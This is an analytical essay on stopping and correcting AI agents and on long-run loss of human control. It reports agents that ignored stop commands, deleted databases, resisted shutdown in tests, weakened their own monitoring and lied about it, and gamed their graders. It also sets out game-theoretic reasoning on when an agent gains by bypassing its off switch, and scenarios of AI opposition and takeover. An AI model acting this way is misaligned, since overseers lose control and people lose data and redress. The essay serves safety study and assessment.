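*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 publicly reported incidents into 12 kinds of failure. Because its definition of an agent includes chatbots, the paper separates incidents in which a person took part at each step from those in which the system took the lead. Four of the 12 kinds concern stopping an agent or undoing its work.

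| What went wrong | Incidents | System in the lead |
|---|---|---|
| People could not easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 36 |
| People could see the problem but had no time to stop it | 60 | 54 |
| Someone tried to stop the agent or take over, and failed | 42 | 17 |
| Nobody could undo the result or put it right | 42 | 20 |

One incident can count in several rows, and the incidents that reach the press aren't representative, so these numbers don't measure how often agents fail. Still, the system was in the lead in 54 of the 60 incidents where people had no time to act, compared with 242 of all 695 incidents.

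In one case, a director at Meta who works on AI alignment watched an agent start deleting the emails in her inbox. She sent it repeated stop commands from her phone, but it carried on. By the time she reached her computer and ended the process, the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

In another, a Cursor coding agent deleted the live database of a company called PocketOS, along with its backups, in about nine seconds, too fast for anyone to type a stop command. The agent had been doing a routine task with an access key that was meant for managing web domains but also allowed it to delete the database.

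Forbidding an action in advance may not work either. A coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a founder's live database despite an explicit order to change nothing. Wang, Zhu and colleagues point out that an agent weighs a typed prohibition against its other instructions. A permission setting that blocks deletion works regardless of how the agent weighs them.

### Why stopping is not the same as undoing

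In a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and waited 81 turns for an answer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses this run to show how small mistakes connect. Stopping the agent or resetting its memory to an earlier point would have ended the waiting, but the account would still have had the wrong name because the name is stored in the company's system.

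The main study covers 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, mostly on research questions. In the runs where the timing could be measured, the error typically entered 18% of the way through and became visible much later. If an agent goes wrong at step 18 of 100 and someone stops it at step 85, up to 67 steps of work may need checking.

In 68 of the 95 runs, the agent had information that contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. Resetting the agent to just before the error would have been enough to correct it in 35 runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop, so the agent would have repeated the error after a reset.

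An AI model, Claude, did the annotation, and nobody has yet checked a sample by hand. In the runs that already had a human label, Claude placed the start of the error within one step of that label 59% of the time, though the human labels were made for a slightly different question. The sample leaves out runs in which agents caught their own mistakes and succeeded. Almost none of the runs changed anything outside a test environment, so undoing an agent's work in a real office is probably harder than these figures suggest.

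### The off-switch game

Sometimes an agent fails to stop because of an ordinary engineering fault, such as a stop command that never reaches the program. Researchers also worry that an agent may have a reason to resist being stopped. A stopped agent can't finish its task, so almost any goal gives it some reason to keep running, even if nobody programmed it to value its own survival.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when an agent would do better by leaving its off switch alone. Their game has one agent and one person:

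1. The agent is considering an action that may help or harm the person. It wants to help but isn't sure which the action would do.
2. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait.
3. If it waits, the person, who knows what the action is worth, either allows it or switches the agent off.

Suppose the agent thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately is worth

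0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the agent waits, a person who never makes mistakes allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The agent gains 4 by waiting, because in four cases out of ten the person prevents a loss of 10. It has no reason to disable the switch, since the person uses it only when the action would do harm.

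Real people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability p, waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − p) × 10 − 0.4 × p × 10 = 6 − 10p

This is more than 2 only when p is below 0.4. If the person errs half the time, waiting is worth 1, so the agent does better by acting on its own. Acting without waiting can be right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

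The more confident the agent is, the more reliable the person must be for waiting to be the better choice. If the agent thinks the action is good with probability q, and q is more than a half, acting is worth 20q − 10 and waiting is worth 10q − 10p. Waiting is better only if p is less than 1 − q, so the agent should defer only if it thinks the person is less likely than the agent to be wrong.

| Agent's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect person | Highest error rate at which waiting is still as good |
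|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any set of beliefs and any pattern of human error. Developers can't solve the problem just by making agents as unsure as possible, because a very unsure agent is of little use. It would also overload its human reviewer if it asked about every step.

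### If the agent misjudges itself or other people

The off-switch game protects people only if the agent accurately estimates how likely its action is to be good. Suppose a good action is worth 10 and a bad one −10. The action has a 60% chance of being good, but the agent believes the chance is 99%, and the person overseeing it errs 5% of the time. The agent expects 9.8 from acting and 9.4 from waiting for the person's decision, so it acts. Acting is actually worth 2 on average, and waiting is worth 5.5. An overconfident agent is therefore the most likely to bypass the off switch, even though the people using it need the switch most.

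An agent may also misunderstand what people want. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that learns a person's preferences from her orders and may disobey an order that looks like a mistake. If the robot has a good model of her preferences, it serves her better than a robot that always obeys. But if the model leaves out something she cares about, the robot obeys too little and can serve her worse. A cleaning robot whose model includes dirt and electricity costs, but not noise, might treat an order to stop at midnight as a mistake.

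Milli and colleagues found that it is safer for a robot's model of human preferences to include too many possible preferences than too few, because the extra ones make the robot more obedient. They also suggest having the robot obey every order at first while it checks how well its model fits those orders. If the fit is poor, the robot should keep obeying.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which an AI system has a 10% chance of a programming error that flips a sign in the formula scoring its actions. The error does harm in half of those cases, or 5% overall. In these cases the system ignores an order to shut down and causes a loss of 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Good outcomes are worth at most 2, so the person giving orders loses on average whatever she orders. If the developers hard-code the system to obey the shutdown order, she can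 gain 0.9 on average.

Hard-coding a stop order can still fail if the faulty system can avoid situations where the order applies. But Carey seems right, for practical purposes, that engineers can check one small stop mechanism much more thoroughly than a model of everything people value.

### Corrigibility

An AI is corrigible if it lets people correct or shut it down without working against them. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) adds that such a system must not deceive its programmers, should repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and should make sure that any systems it builds are corrigible too.

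Researchers have tried to design a goal that would make an agent obey a shutdown button and otherwise do its job. Suppose finishing the job is worth 10 to the agent. If shutting down is worth 0, the agent has a reason to stop people from pressing the button. If shutting down is worth 20, it has a reason to get them to press it, perhaps by behaving badly. If shutting down is also worth 10, it has no reason to do either. An approach called utility indifference therefore keeps adjusting the reward so that the two outcomes are equally valuable to the agent.

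This still fails in two ways. First, an agent has no incentive to make the other systems it builds obey the shutdown button. For example, an agent writing software to run construction machinery would not give up even a little reward to make the machines obey, because whether they obey doesn't affect its reward.

The second is that the agent arranges its own shutdown whenever it has bad luck, because the adjustment makes it plan as if nobody will press the button. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the toss is worth 5 on average. But if the agent builds a device that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The agent counts only those cases, so it values the plan at 10 and builds the device.

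In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose giving an AI the goal of being shut down. If such an AI escaped human control, it would switch itself off. The main objection, which Soares and colleagues had already raised, is that the AI might manipulate or threaten people into shutting it down. Goldstein and Robinson think this problem is less serious than it looks.

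Another philosopher, Elliott Thornley, has proved a more general result. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what happens if it keeps running will try to prevent the button press, and one that prefers what happens if it shuts down will try to cause it. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, questions the assumption that the agent cares only about results and not about whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to.

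Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference between running for a shorter or a longer time. They would choose only between outcomes of the same length, so they would have no reason to delay their shutdown. Thorstad's main criticism of technical solutions to the shutdown problem is that they impose a high "safety tax" by making AI systems less capable. Whether the added safety justifies that loss of capability depends partly on how often agents resist shutdown.

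### How often agents ignore a stop request

Thorstad reviews an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models solved maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that continuing would trigger their shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling them to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by giving clearer instructions. Some of what looked like resistance may therefore have been confusion about which instruction took priority.

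*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) ran a larger test on newer models. It took recordings of agents doing software tasks, inserted a request to stop partway through, and looked at what the model did next. The model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from the authorised operator. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks.

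The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2, the set with the most failures. The last column comes from a separate test that didn't use signatures, in which fake stop requests were hidden in files the agent had to read. Stopping was the wrong response in that test, because anyone who can edit a file could halt an agent that obeys such requests.

| Model | Ignored a real request, signature available | Ignored a real request, no signature | Stopped for a fake request |
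|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

When requests to stop were unsigned, the models that were hardest to fool with fakes often ignored real requests. Claude Fable 5 ignored 23% of real requests but stopped for only one fake, while Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed nearly every real request and most of the fakes. With signatures, Fable 5 obeyed every real request in this set. An organisation that gives its agents no way to recognise a genuine order therefore contributes to these failures.

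Signatures didn't prevent every failure to stop. In tests based on real developers' sessions, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models kept going to finish work that was nearly done. When an order to stop mentioned that its budget was running out, Kimi K3 took the order as a reason to hurry. In most failures on the two standard sets of tasks, the model silently issued its next command, so a monitor that looks only for explicit refusals would miss them.

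Even a low failure rate matters for an organisation with many agents. If 0.3% of agents fail to stop when told to, an order to stop 10,000 would leave about 30 running. Biyani and colleagues tested only how models respond once a request to stop arrives, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would have passed. The models were also pursuing goals the testers had given them, and an agent with an unwanted goal of its own might resist more.

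### Agents that weaken their own monitoring

A stop command is useful only if somebody knows when to send it. In October 2026, ABC News reported OpenAI's account of two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied it. OpenAI said the behavior could be "benign" over-persistence, in which agents try too hard to finish their tasks, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

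The long-term remedy depends on the cause. Clearer instructions might correct an overzealous agent, but they would do little about one that is trying to avoid supervision. In either case, the immediate remedy is to prevent agents from changing the monitoring at all.

Google's results were more reassuring. Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, although in rare cases during training it tried to exploit the way it was graded. Such tests cover only the situations that the testers thought of, and testers have more trouble learning why a model behaved well if they cannot see all of its reasoning. The evaluation group METR reported in October 2026 that two outside researchers had found several ways an agent could avoid OpenAI's internal monitoring.

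### What an assessor should test

An assessor should test the stop command while the agents are busy, ideally on a copy of the live system. She can start as many agents as the organisation normally runs, send the command from the device that staff would use, and measure the time until the last action finishes. She should also check whether the command stops scheduled jobs and any other agents that the original ones have started.

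The number of actions an agent takes after going wrong is

actions per second × (seconds to notice + seconds to stop)

If an agent takes four actions a second, staff need a minute to notice a problem, and the stop command takes another five seconds to work, the agent completes 260 actions before it stops. An instant stop command would prevent only 20 of them. The organisation therefore needs to require approval before any action that nobody can undo.

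One successful stop is weak evidence that an agent will stop reliably. Even after 300 successful stops in a row, a failure rate of 1% is plausible by the rule of three. The result also covers only the kinds of task and request that the assessor tried. In the sessions with real developers, Qwen 3.8 27B ignored 6.1% of all stop requests but 18.2% of those that simply told it to stop. The assessor should therefore vary the wording and timing of the requests. She should also test a method that doesn't need the agent's cooperation, such as ending the process and cancelling its access keys.

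A sudden stop can be dangerous. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent running heavy machinery on a building site, where halting everything at once might endanger people nearby. An office agent that stops halfway through moving records may leave some in both places and others in neither. After each stop, the assessor should check the state of the work as well as whether the agent has stopped acting.

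To check an agent's permissions, an assessor should find out everything its access keys allow, regardless of why the organisation issued them. Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. Kiro took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. An assessor can use the agent's own keys in a test environment to try forbidden actions and see whether the system blocks them. Those actions should include switching off the monitoring and editing the logs.

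The logs also need testing, since an agent's account of what it did may be false. The assessor can choose a finished run and ask a staff member to use only the log to list every file, account and payment the agent changed. She then compares the list with the actual records. After a real incident, staff would probably fail to reverse any change missing from the list.

Finally, she should have staff undo a sample of the agent's actions. The difficulty depends on the type of action.

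| Action | What staff need to undo it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a file | A backup that the agent can't delete | Loss of work done since the backup |
| Paying the wrong person | That person's or the bank's cooperation | Delay, fees or the whole loss |
| Giving away someone's place in a queue | Authority over the queue | Harm to the person who lost the place |
| Emailing private data to an outsider | Nothing reliably works | The outsider's knowledge of the data |

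The queue example comes from a real incident. An agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list and could not put them back. That member had never used the agent, so the assessor should also check how the organisation would find and notify outsiders harmed by its agents. She should also time the repairs. If each takes five minutes, one person would need nearly 22 hours to reverse the 260 actions in the example.

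## Judging whether society could change course after relying on flawed goals

An organisation that can stop its agents and undo their work may see no reason to do so, because every figure it tracks is improving. A whole society could end up in the same position if its companies, police forces and legislatures all rely on AI systems with flawed goals.

### Christiano's account of a slow failure

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes how this might happen if developers can't make AI systems that try to do what people want. Half of the post is about systems that seek influence for themselves. The half relevant here starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and those that are hard to measure.

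A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whichever works. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because nobody can quickly check whether his answer is right. Institutions already favour goals they can measure, such as reducing reported crimes rather than actual crimes. Christiano argues that machine learning will increase the advantage of measurable goals, because it can search through a huge number of strategies for any goal that has a score.

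People therefore give the systems proxy goals, and for a time they can fix the proxies that go wrong. Suppose a police force sets its AI to reduce complaints, and the AI makes complaining harder. The force could add a survey of how safe residents feel. If the AI then creates a false sense of security, the force could forbid that. But the system grows more complicated, and eventually nobody can find the manipulation without help. The force then uses AI to choose the fixes, and judges that AI by another measurable target, perhaps over a longer period. Christiano expects that large-scale fixes will eventually be opposed by millions of systems pursuing simple goals.

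In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano explained why sensible people might keep patching flawed AI systems. If a system fakes its figures to look good in a weekly review, its owners can judge it on the whole month instead. That fixes every failure they have seen, and any that remain must take longer to appear. By the time the reviews cover three years, people may be able to check the systems only through other systems, which developers have also trained to get good reviews. All of them might then score best by deceiving people permanently or by taking control of the reviews. In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he says companies are likely to automate even the work of understanding a field well enough to use AI in it.

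People may never all agree that something has gone wrong. They really do get richer for a while, and a country that slows down falls behind its rivals economically and militarily.

In a comment on the post, Tobias Baumann asked why AI should make this worse. Human organisations already chase measurable targets, he argued, and a generally intelligent system should be able to pursue other goals. Christiano agreed that AI need not favour measurable targets, but he was describing what he thought most likely with machine learning, which tries many things and repeats what works. His answer depends on how developers train AI, so better training methods could make it out of date.

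### When optimising an incomplete goal does harm

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves under what conditions a fixed proxy leads to unlimited harm. In its model, people always want more of each of several attributes of the world, but resources are limited. An AI system receives a proxy that covers only some of these attributes, and it keeps increasing the proxy's value.

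Two attributes are enough to see the problem, as in this example adapted from Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, a forthcoming philosophy paper. Suppose a benefits office cares equally about the speed, x, and the accuracy, y, of its decisions, so the true value of its work is x + y. Neither can fall below 0, and the office's resources limit it to

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

Each further point of speed or accuracy takes twice as many resources as the one before. The office can measure only speed, so it tells its AI to maximise speed.

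| Stage | Speed | Accuracy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| AI has used the spare resources | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| AI has given up one point of accuracy | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| AI has given up two points | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| AI has given up all accuracy | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

True value rises at first because the AI uses spare resources. After that, the AI can increase speed only by reducing accuracy, and giving up the last point of accuracy adds less than a tenth of a point of speed. The harm would have no limit if accuracy could keep falling. Speed can never exceed about 4.32, so with accuracy at −10 the true value would be about −5.7, and the AI could still gain a tiny amount of speed by reducing accuracy further.

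Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers any number of attributes. It has two conditions:

- Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or worse than any level of value one cares to name. More exactly, for every level of value, the states that are affordable and at least that good must form a compact set.
- Some attribute missing from the proxy must be able to fall low enough.

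Under these conditions, whatever method the AI uses, optimising any fixed incomplete proxy eventually brings true value down to any level, however low. Compactness is also necessary, because without it some incomplete proxy doesn't have this effect. The conditions fit many ordinary cases in which each attribute matters less, or takes more resources to increase, as people get more of it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell worked through a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. Whichever two they put in the proxy, total value eventually fell below its starting level.

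### When regular updates prevent the harm

The outlook is better if people can change the proxy as they go. Suppose the benefits office reviews its AI when speed has reached 4 and accuracy has fallen to 2. At that point, a small gain in accuracy takes a quarter of the resources of an equal gain in speed. If the office switches the target to accuracy, the AI trades some speed for accuracy, and true value rises to its maximum of 6.64 when both are at 3.32. The office then has to stop the AI or switch the target again to keep accuracy from overshooting as speed did.

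Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that such updates guarantee improvement, as long as people always target the attributes where extra resources add the most value. Their guarantee needs several other conditions:

- The AI must not waste anything, so it reduces an unmeasured attribute only to improve a measured one.
- It must change the world slowly compared with the time between reviews.
- It must not stop people from changing the proxy.

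The guarantee also stops holding once the best attributes left out of the proxy matter as much as those in it. If the AI can be wasteful, it might destroy a great deal for a tiny gain on the proxy, and the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately.

Christiano's story can be read as these conditions failing in turn. The world changes too fast for the reviews, people lose track of what matters most, and finally the systems oppose new targets. Whether the proof gives reason for hope or worry therefore depends on whether institutions can keep the conditions in place.

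### Doubts about the proof

Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition. It doesn't guarantee that anyone ends up worse off, because the unmeasured attribute may not be able to fall far. If the benefits office starts with speed and accuracy both at 2, its true value is 4, and even an AI that gives up all accuracy raises this to 4.25. Compactness also rules out any view that puts a limit on how bad things can get, although proxies can fail on such views too.

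Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds if some unmeasured attribute is currently above its minimum and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present. The office that starts at 3 and 3 meets this condition because its current value is 6, and it can't get more than 4.25 with no accuracy. The office that starts at 2 and 2 doesn't meet it. An assessor could ask whether a real institution's best possible figures could make up for losing everything it doesn't measure.

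Neth also doubts that people could update proxies as the proof requires. To choose the next target, they would have to know how much every attribute currently matters, including those they left out because they couldn't measure them. A less demanding strategy, which Neth calls "chill optimization", is to stop whenever things are getting worse and look for a better proxy. People then need to know only whether things are getting better or worse, but even that can be hard to judge if the harm comes late, or if a natural disaster makes things worse while the AI is helping.

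Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a bleaker result about sufficiently capable AI with any fixed goal that scores only outcomes. If any particular safe outcome has only a one in a million chance of being achievable, the designers would have to identify roughly a million safe outcomes in advance for the AI to have one it could reach. In their example, an agent running software for an energy grid has to reduce outages and pass simulated tests. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger shutdowns and alters the simulator, which risks a huge blackout. An incompetent agent would do little harm, and limiting an agent's capability by the right amount can make it useful. The main theorem assumes that learning whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues argue that relaxing this assumption would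 not help much, but they leave open whether continual updating could avert catastrophe.

Not every proxy fails when optimised hard, according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026). Much depends on how extreme the proxy's errors can be. If true value varies more widely than the errors do, the highest scores mostly go to things that are really good. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) finds that as extreme errors become more common than extreme successes, further optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful. Language models show a milder pattern, described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Training a model too hard on a score that stands in for users' satisfaction makes it more useful at first and then less so, for instance because it learns to give long, confident answers that don't help.

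### Clarke's five mechanisms of lock-in

A bad proxy does lasting damage only if people can't replace it. Lock-in is a state that people can no longer reverse, even if most of them want to. In *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, Clarke (2020) identifies five mechanisms that could turn Christiano's story into lock-in and looks for historical examples of each.

| Mechanism | How it blocks a change of course | Clarke's precedents |
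|---|---|---|
| Short-term incentives | Anyone who gives up AI alone loses money, votes or power to rivals | Climate change, farming, New Zealand |
| Regulatory capture | People who profit from the systems lobby against limits | Climate change |
| Real ambiguity | The figures look good, and the harm is hard to document | Climate change, New Zealand |
| Dependence | Society can't function without the systems, and people have lost the skills to replace them | Farming |
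| Opposition | The systems mislead people or resist new goals | New Zealand |

Clarke says that incentives, capture and ambiguity cause delay, but is less consistent about dependence. In the post's summary, Clarke groups it with opposition as a cause of permanent lock-in, but later treats it as one more source of delay and difficulty. The later view seems closer to the truth. If research showed that electricity would slowly ruin the future, people would probably keep using it because giving it up would be so disruptive. They could still retrain and rebuild over decades if they were willing to accept the disruption. As with a benefits office whose staff have forgotten the manual procedure, the change gets harder the longer they wait, so dependence could become permanent in practice if no generation is willing to make the change.

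Opposition from the AI systems can prevent a change even when people are willing to accept the losses it would bring. Clarke describes a mild form, in which the systems make life look so good that few people want a change, and a stronger one, in which they actively resist. How far they would go depends on how general they are. A police AI that has to minimise complaints by the end of each day would gain nothing from a long propaganda campaign, though it might offer better protection to people who don't complain. A more general system could divide its critics or cut funding for research into better goals.

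Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, commented on Clarke's post that he expects lock-in mainly because of dependence and opposition, and less because of the other three factors. He questioned Clarke's example of short-term incentives, police forces' use of crime-prediction software that is biased against people of colour. He argued that people might choose the software even after careful thought if the alternative were more crime, higher costs and purely human bias. Clarke accepted this, but replied that each use of such software could entrench it and set a precedent for more capable systems.

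They also disagreed about whether AI would make institutions harder to understand. Shah thought machine-learning systems were easier to interpret than human brains, so replacing individual workers with AI shouldn't make much difference. Another commenter, Ofer, objected that a newspaper editor can explain why a story is on the front page, but it is harder to find out why Facebook's algorithm showed someone a post. Shah accepted that an AI system that replaced a whole institution would probably be harder to understand than the institution, but he thought it would be too late to prevent the failure by then. If he is right, people have to act while AI is still replacing individual workers.

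### How well the precedents fit

Climate change is good evidence that society can be slow to change course. Burning fossil fuels is profitable for each company even though everyone suffers from it, and Clarke reports that five oil companies spent €251 million lobbying the EU from 2010. But the irreversible damage is physical, as Clarke acknowledges. Power stations can't act to prevent their own closure, so this case doesn't show that people can lose the ability to change their energy system.

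Farming lasted even though it arguably made life worse for thousands of years through epidemics, hard labour and a poorer diet (researchers disagree about the evidence on diet). Farming communities grew larger and displaced foragers, and after some generations they had too many people to feed by foraging and no longer remembered how to do it. This history is Clarke's best evidence that dependence can last, but it is weaker evidence that the result stays bad, since farming also made possible the medicine and machinery that later improved people's lives.

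The colonisation of New Zealand comes closest to Christiano's story. In 1769 the Māori were the only people there. Each tribe gained by trading land for guns and tools, and those without guns suffered terribly in wars between tribes. Around 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi, when trade with the British was making many Māori better off. In 1848 alone, the British bought over 30% of the country for about NZ$225,000 in today's money. Once established, they broke agreements, confiscated land and fought wars, and by 1872 they had much of the power over the country's future.

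Shah thought the case quite analogous to how he would expect an AI failure to happen. It shows how a series of reasonable bargains can leave people unable to reverse them. In 1975 New Zealand did set up the Waitangi Tribunal to hear claims that the Crown had broken the treaty, and settlements have since returned some land and money, but this redress depended on the consent of the side that had gained the power. The British also arrived with their own interests, so the analogy holds only if AI systems would oppose people in a similar way, which is the point in dispute.

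In all three cases, people lost something they couldn't easily get back. Clarke recommends looking for cases where the same mechanisms operated but lock-in did not follow. Until someone does, the precedents show that lock-in is possible but not how likely it is.

### Shulman's argument that the middle is unstable

Christiano's story contains a long middle stage in which people still have some influence but their values are only one force among many. In comments on the post, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that such a stage wouldn't last. People with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to reverse harms such as social media's manipulation of its users. If people had lost the power to reverse those harms, they would go on to lose nearly all control over the future. He allowed that AI systems and their robot armies might rule some countries while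 people kept control of others.

Christiano didn't answer this argument in that thread. His replies there came before it and concerned Shulman's earlier complaint that the post hid how violent the end could be. Christiano agreed that a takeover would probably follow soon after people lost control, perhaps within about a year. He also agreed that it was misleading for the half of the post about proxy goals to end with human values surviving among the stars. But he thought the decisive stage came earlier. He thought developers could probably train AI to produce results that look acceptable on video, and the videos might still look fine after things had gone badly wrong. Shulman answered that an AI could tamper with the cameras. Christiano thought weaker AI systems could spot early signs of tampering for a long time, though not forever.

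They also had different typical failures in mind. Christiano's median expectation was that people would solve the alignment problem well enough to avoid catastrophe, so the failures he pictured were near misses. Someone who expects things to go badly will picture more complete failures.

Another commenter, SoerenMind, raised a difficulty for Shulman's hopeful scenario. Partly aligned AI might aim at the wrong thing when asked to improve alignment. This wouldn't matter if people could check its solutions, but then supervising AI would have been fairly easy in the first place.

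Whether the middle is unstable depends partly on where new faults come from. Suppose a society relies on 100 bad proxies and repairs some of them each year. If the remaining ones create new ones, for example by misleading the people who set other targets, small differences in the repair rate compound. If new ones arise at a steady rate for unrelated reasons, the number of bad proxies levels off.

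| How new bad proxies arise | 30% repaired each year | 10% repaired each year |
|---|---|---|
| One for every five left unrepaired | About 17 after ten years | About 216 after ten years |
| Six a year, whatever the total | Settles at 20 | Settles at 60 |

If existing faults cause new ones, the society moves towards one of Shulman's extremes, but if new faults arise at a steady rate, it can stay between them indefinitely. His argument also holds only if whoever could reverse the damage wants to. Australia's government could have stopped Robodebt at any time, but kept it going for years because it expected to save money.

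Christiano later moved some way towards Shulman's more pessimistic scenario. A reader commenting on the original post quotes him as saying that AI systems seeking power are "the main way the problem is locked in". In the interview with Filan, he said people might be unable to take work back from AI because they may have no comparably efficient alternative, and because the systems may be able to stop them by the time they are sure something is wrong. He still expected a gradual drift, mainly because he doubted that people would push back very hard. He estimated that failure to align AI makes the future 10% to 20% worse on average, including the chance that things go well. In his 2021 story *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, society handles AI more competently than he expects but still fails, because alignment is also harder than he expects.

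### Facts that would favour each view

Shulman's argument implies that societies will soon show clear signs of either recovery or near-total loss, while Christiano's story implies a period of drift between the two. That period could be short in calendar time if AI speeds everything up.

| What to check | Recovery | Drift | Near-total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results after a repair | Independent measures improve too | Only the target improves | Nobody can take an independent measure |
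| Time needed to find faults | Falling | Steady or slowly rising | Faults stay hidden |
| Checks on AI reviewers | People can verify a sample | Only specialists with AI help can | Only other AI systems can |
| Attempts to change a system's goal | Owners agree and systems comply | Owners refuse or delay | Systems prevent the change |

Police statistics are a simple example of the first check. Clarke describes CompStat, a system that American police forces use to track crime and judge officers. In one year, New York's reported crime was down 80%, but officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%. The target had misled the public, and people could find this out because the officers knew and were willing to talk. If AI systems did the officers' work, investigators would need another source, such as a survey of crime victims that the systems couldn't influence.

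The evidence from AI cases so far is mixed. OpenAI noticed within days that ChatGPT had begun to flatter people, and it restored the previous version. Google's accidental penalty made a model mention its shortcuts less often without making it take fewer. OpenAI's agents have weakened their own monitoring, which is closer to opposition, although the cause is unclear. All of these cases involved single systems that their owners could still change, so they are weak evidence about a society in which thousands of systems depend on one another.

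The speed of change will affect whether people act on such warning signs. Clarke suggests that very slow harm is easy to ignore, as with climate change, while very fast harm may leave no time to respond. Clarke thinks faster progress is probably worse on balance, because institutions move slowly even when alarmed. One precaution is to publish a description of the early warning signs in advance. If independent measures then began to diverge from the official figures, people could point to a written prediction, and the responsible institutions would find it harder to treat each case as an isolated fault.

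## Judging whether people keep leverage once their work is not needed

A published list of warning signs helps only if people can make institutions act on it. Much of their power to do that comes from institutions needing their work. DoorDash drivers could press for better pay by declining orders because the company needed people to deliver the food. A government that ignores its citizens still needs some of them to collect taxes, run offices and carry weapons. AI could end the need for these workers even if every system worked properly and obeyed its owner.

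### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make the case in six steps:

1. The economy, culture and the state broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People influence them through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and also simply because all three run on human work and thought.
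3. If AI does the work, people lose the influence that came from being needed, and their deliberate acts count for less too.
4. Some of what these systems reward is already bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Problems spread, because economic power can buy political influence, which can bring more economic power.
6. If all three go wrong together, people may no longer be able to command resources or influence outcomes, and may even struggle to survive.

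The argument depends mostly on the third step. A strike works only if the employer can't do without the strikers. A boycott hurts a company only if the people boycotting it have money to spend, and most people get theirs by working. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century.

People could still vote if they lost their jobs, but governments have looked after voters partly because they depended on them for revenue. Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from taxes on people's work and spending. Letting data centres take over farmland would bring in another $3 billion but reduce people's tax payments by 10%, or $8 billion, so even a selfish government would have a reason to refuse. If AI companies paid most of the tax and people paid only $10 billion, the same 10% fall would lose the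 government $1 billion, leaving it $2 billion better off. Voters could still remove the government, but it would no longer have a financial reason to protect them.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this future with rentier states, whose governments live on income such as oil revenue and so need their citizens less. Norway is an exception, but it was an established democracy long before it found oil in 1969, and it still taxes its workers heavily. Its example suggests that good institutions can survive a windfall, but not that they would survive if hardly anyone's work were needed.

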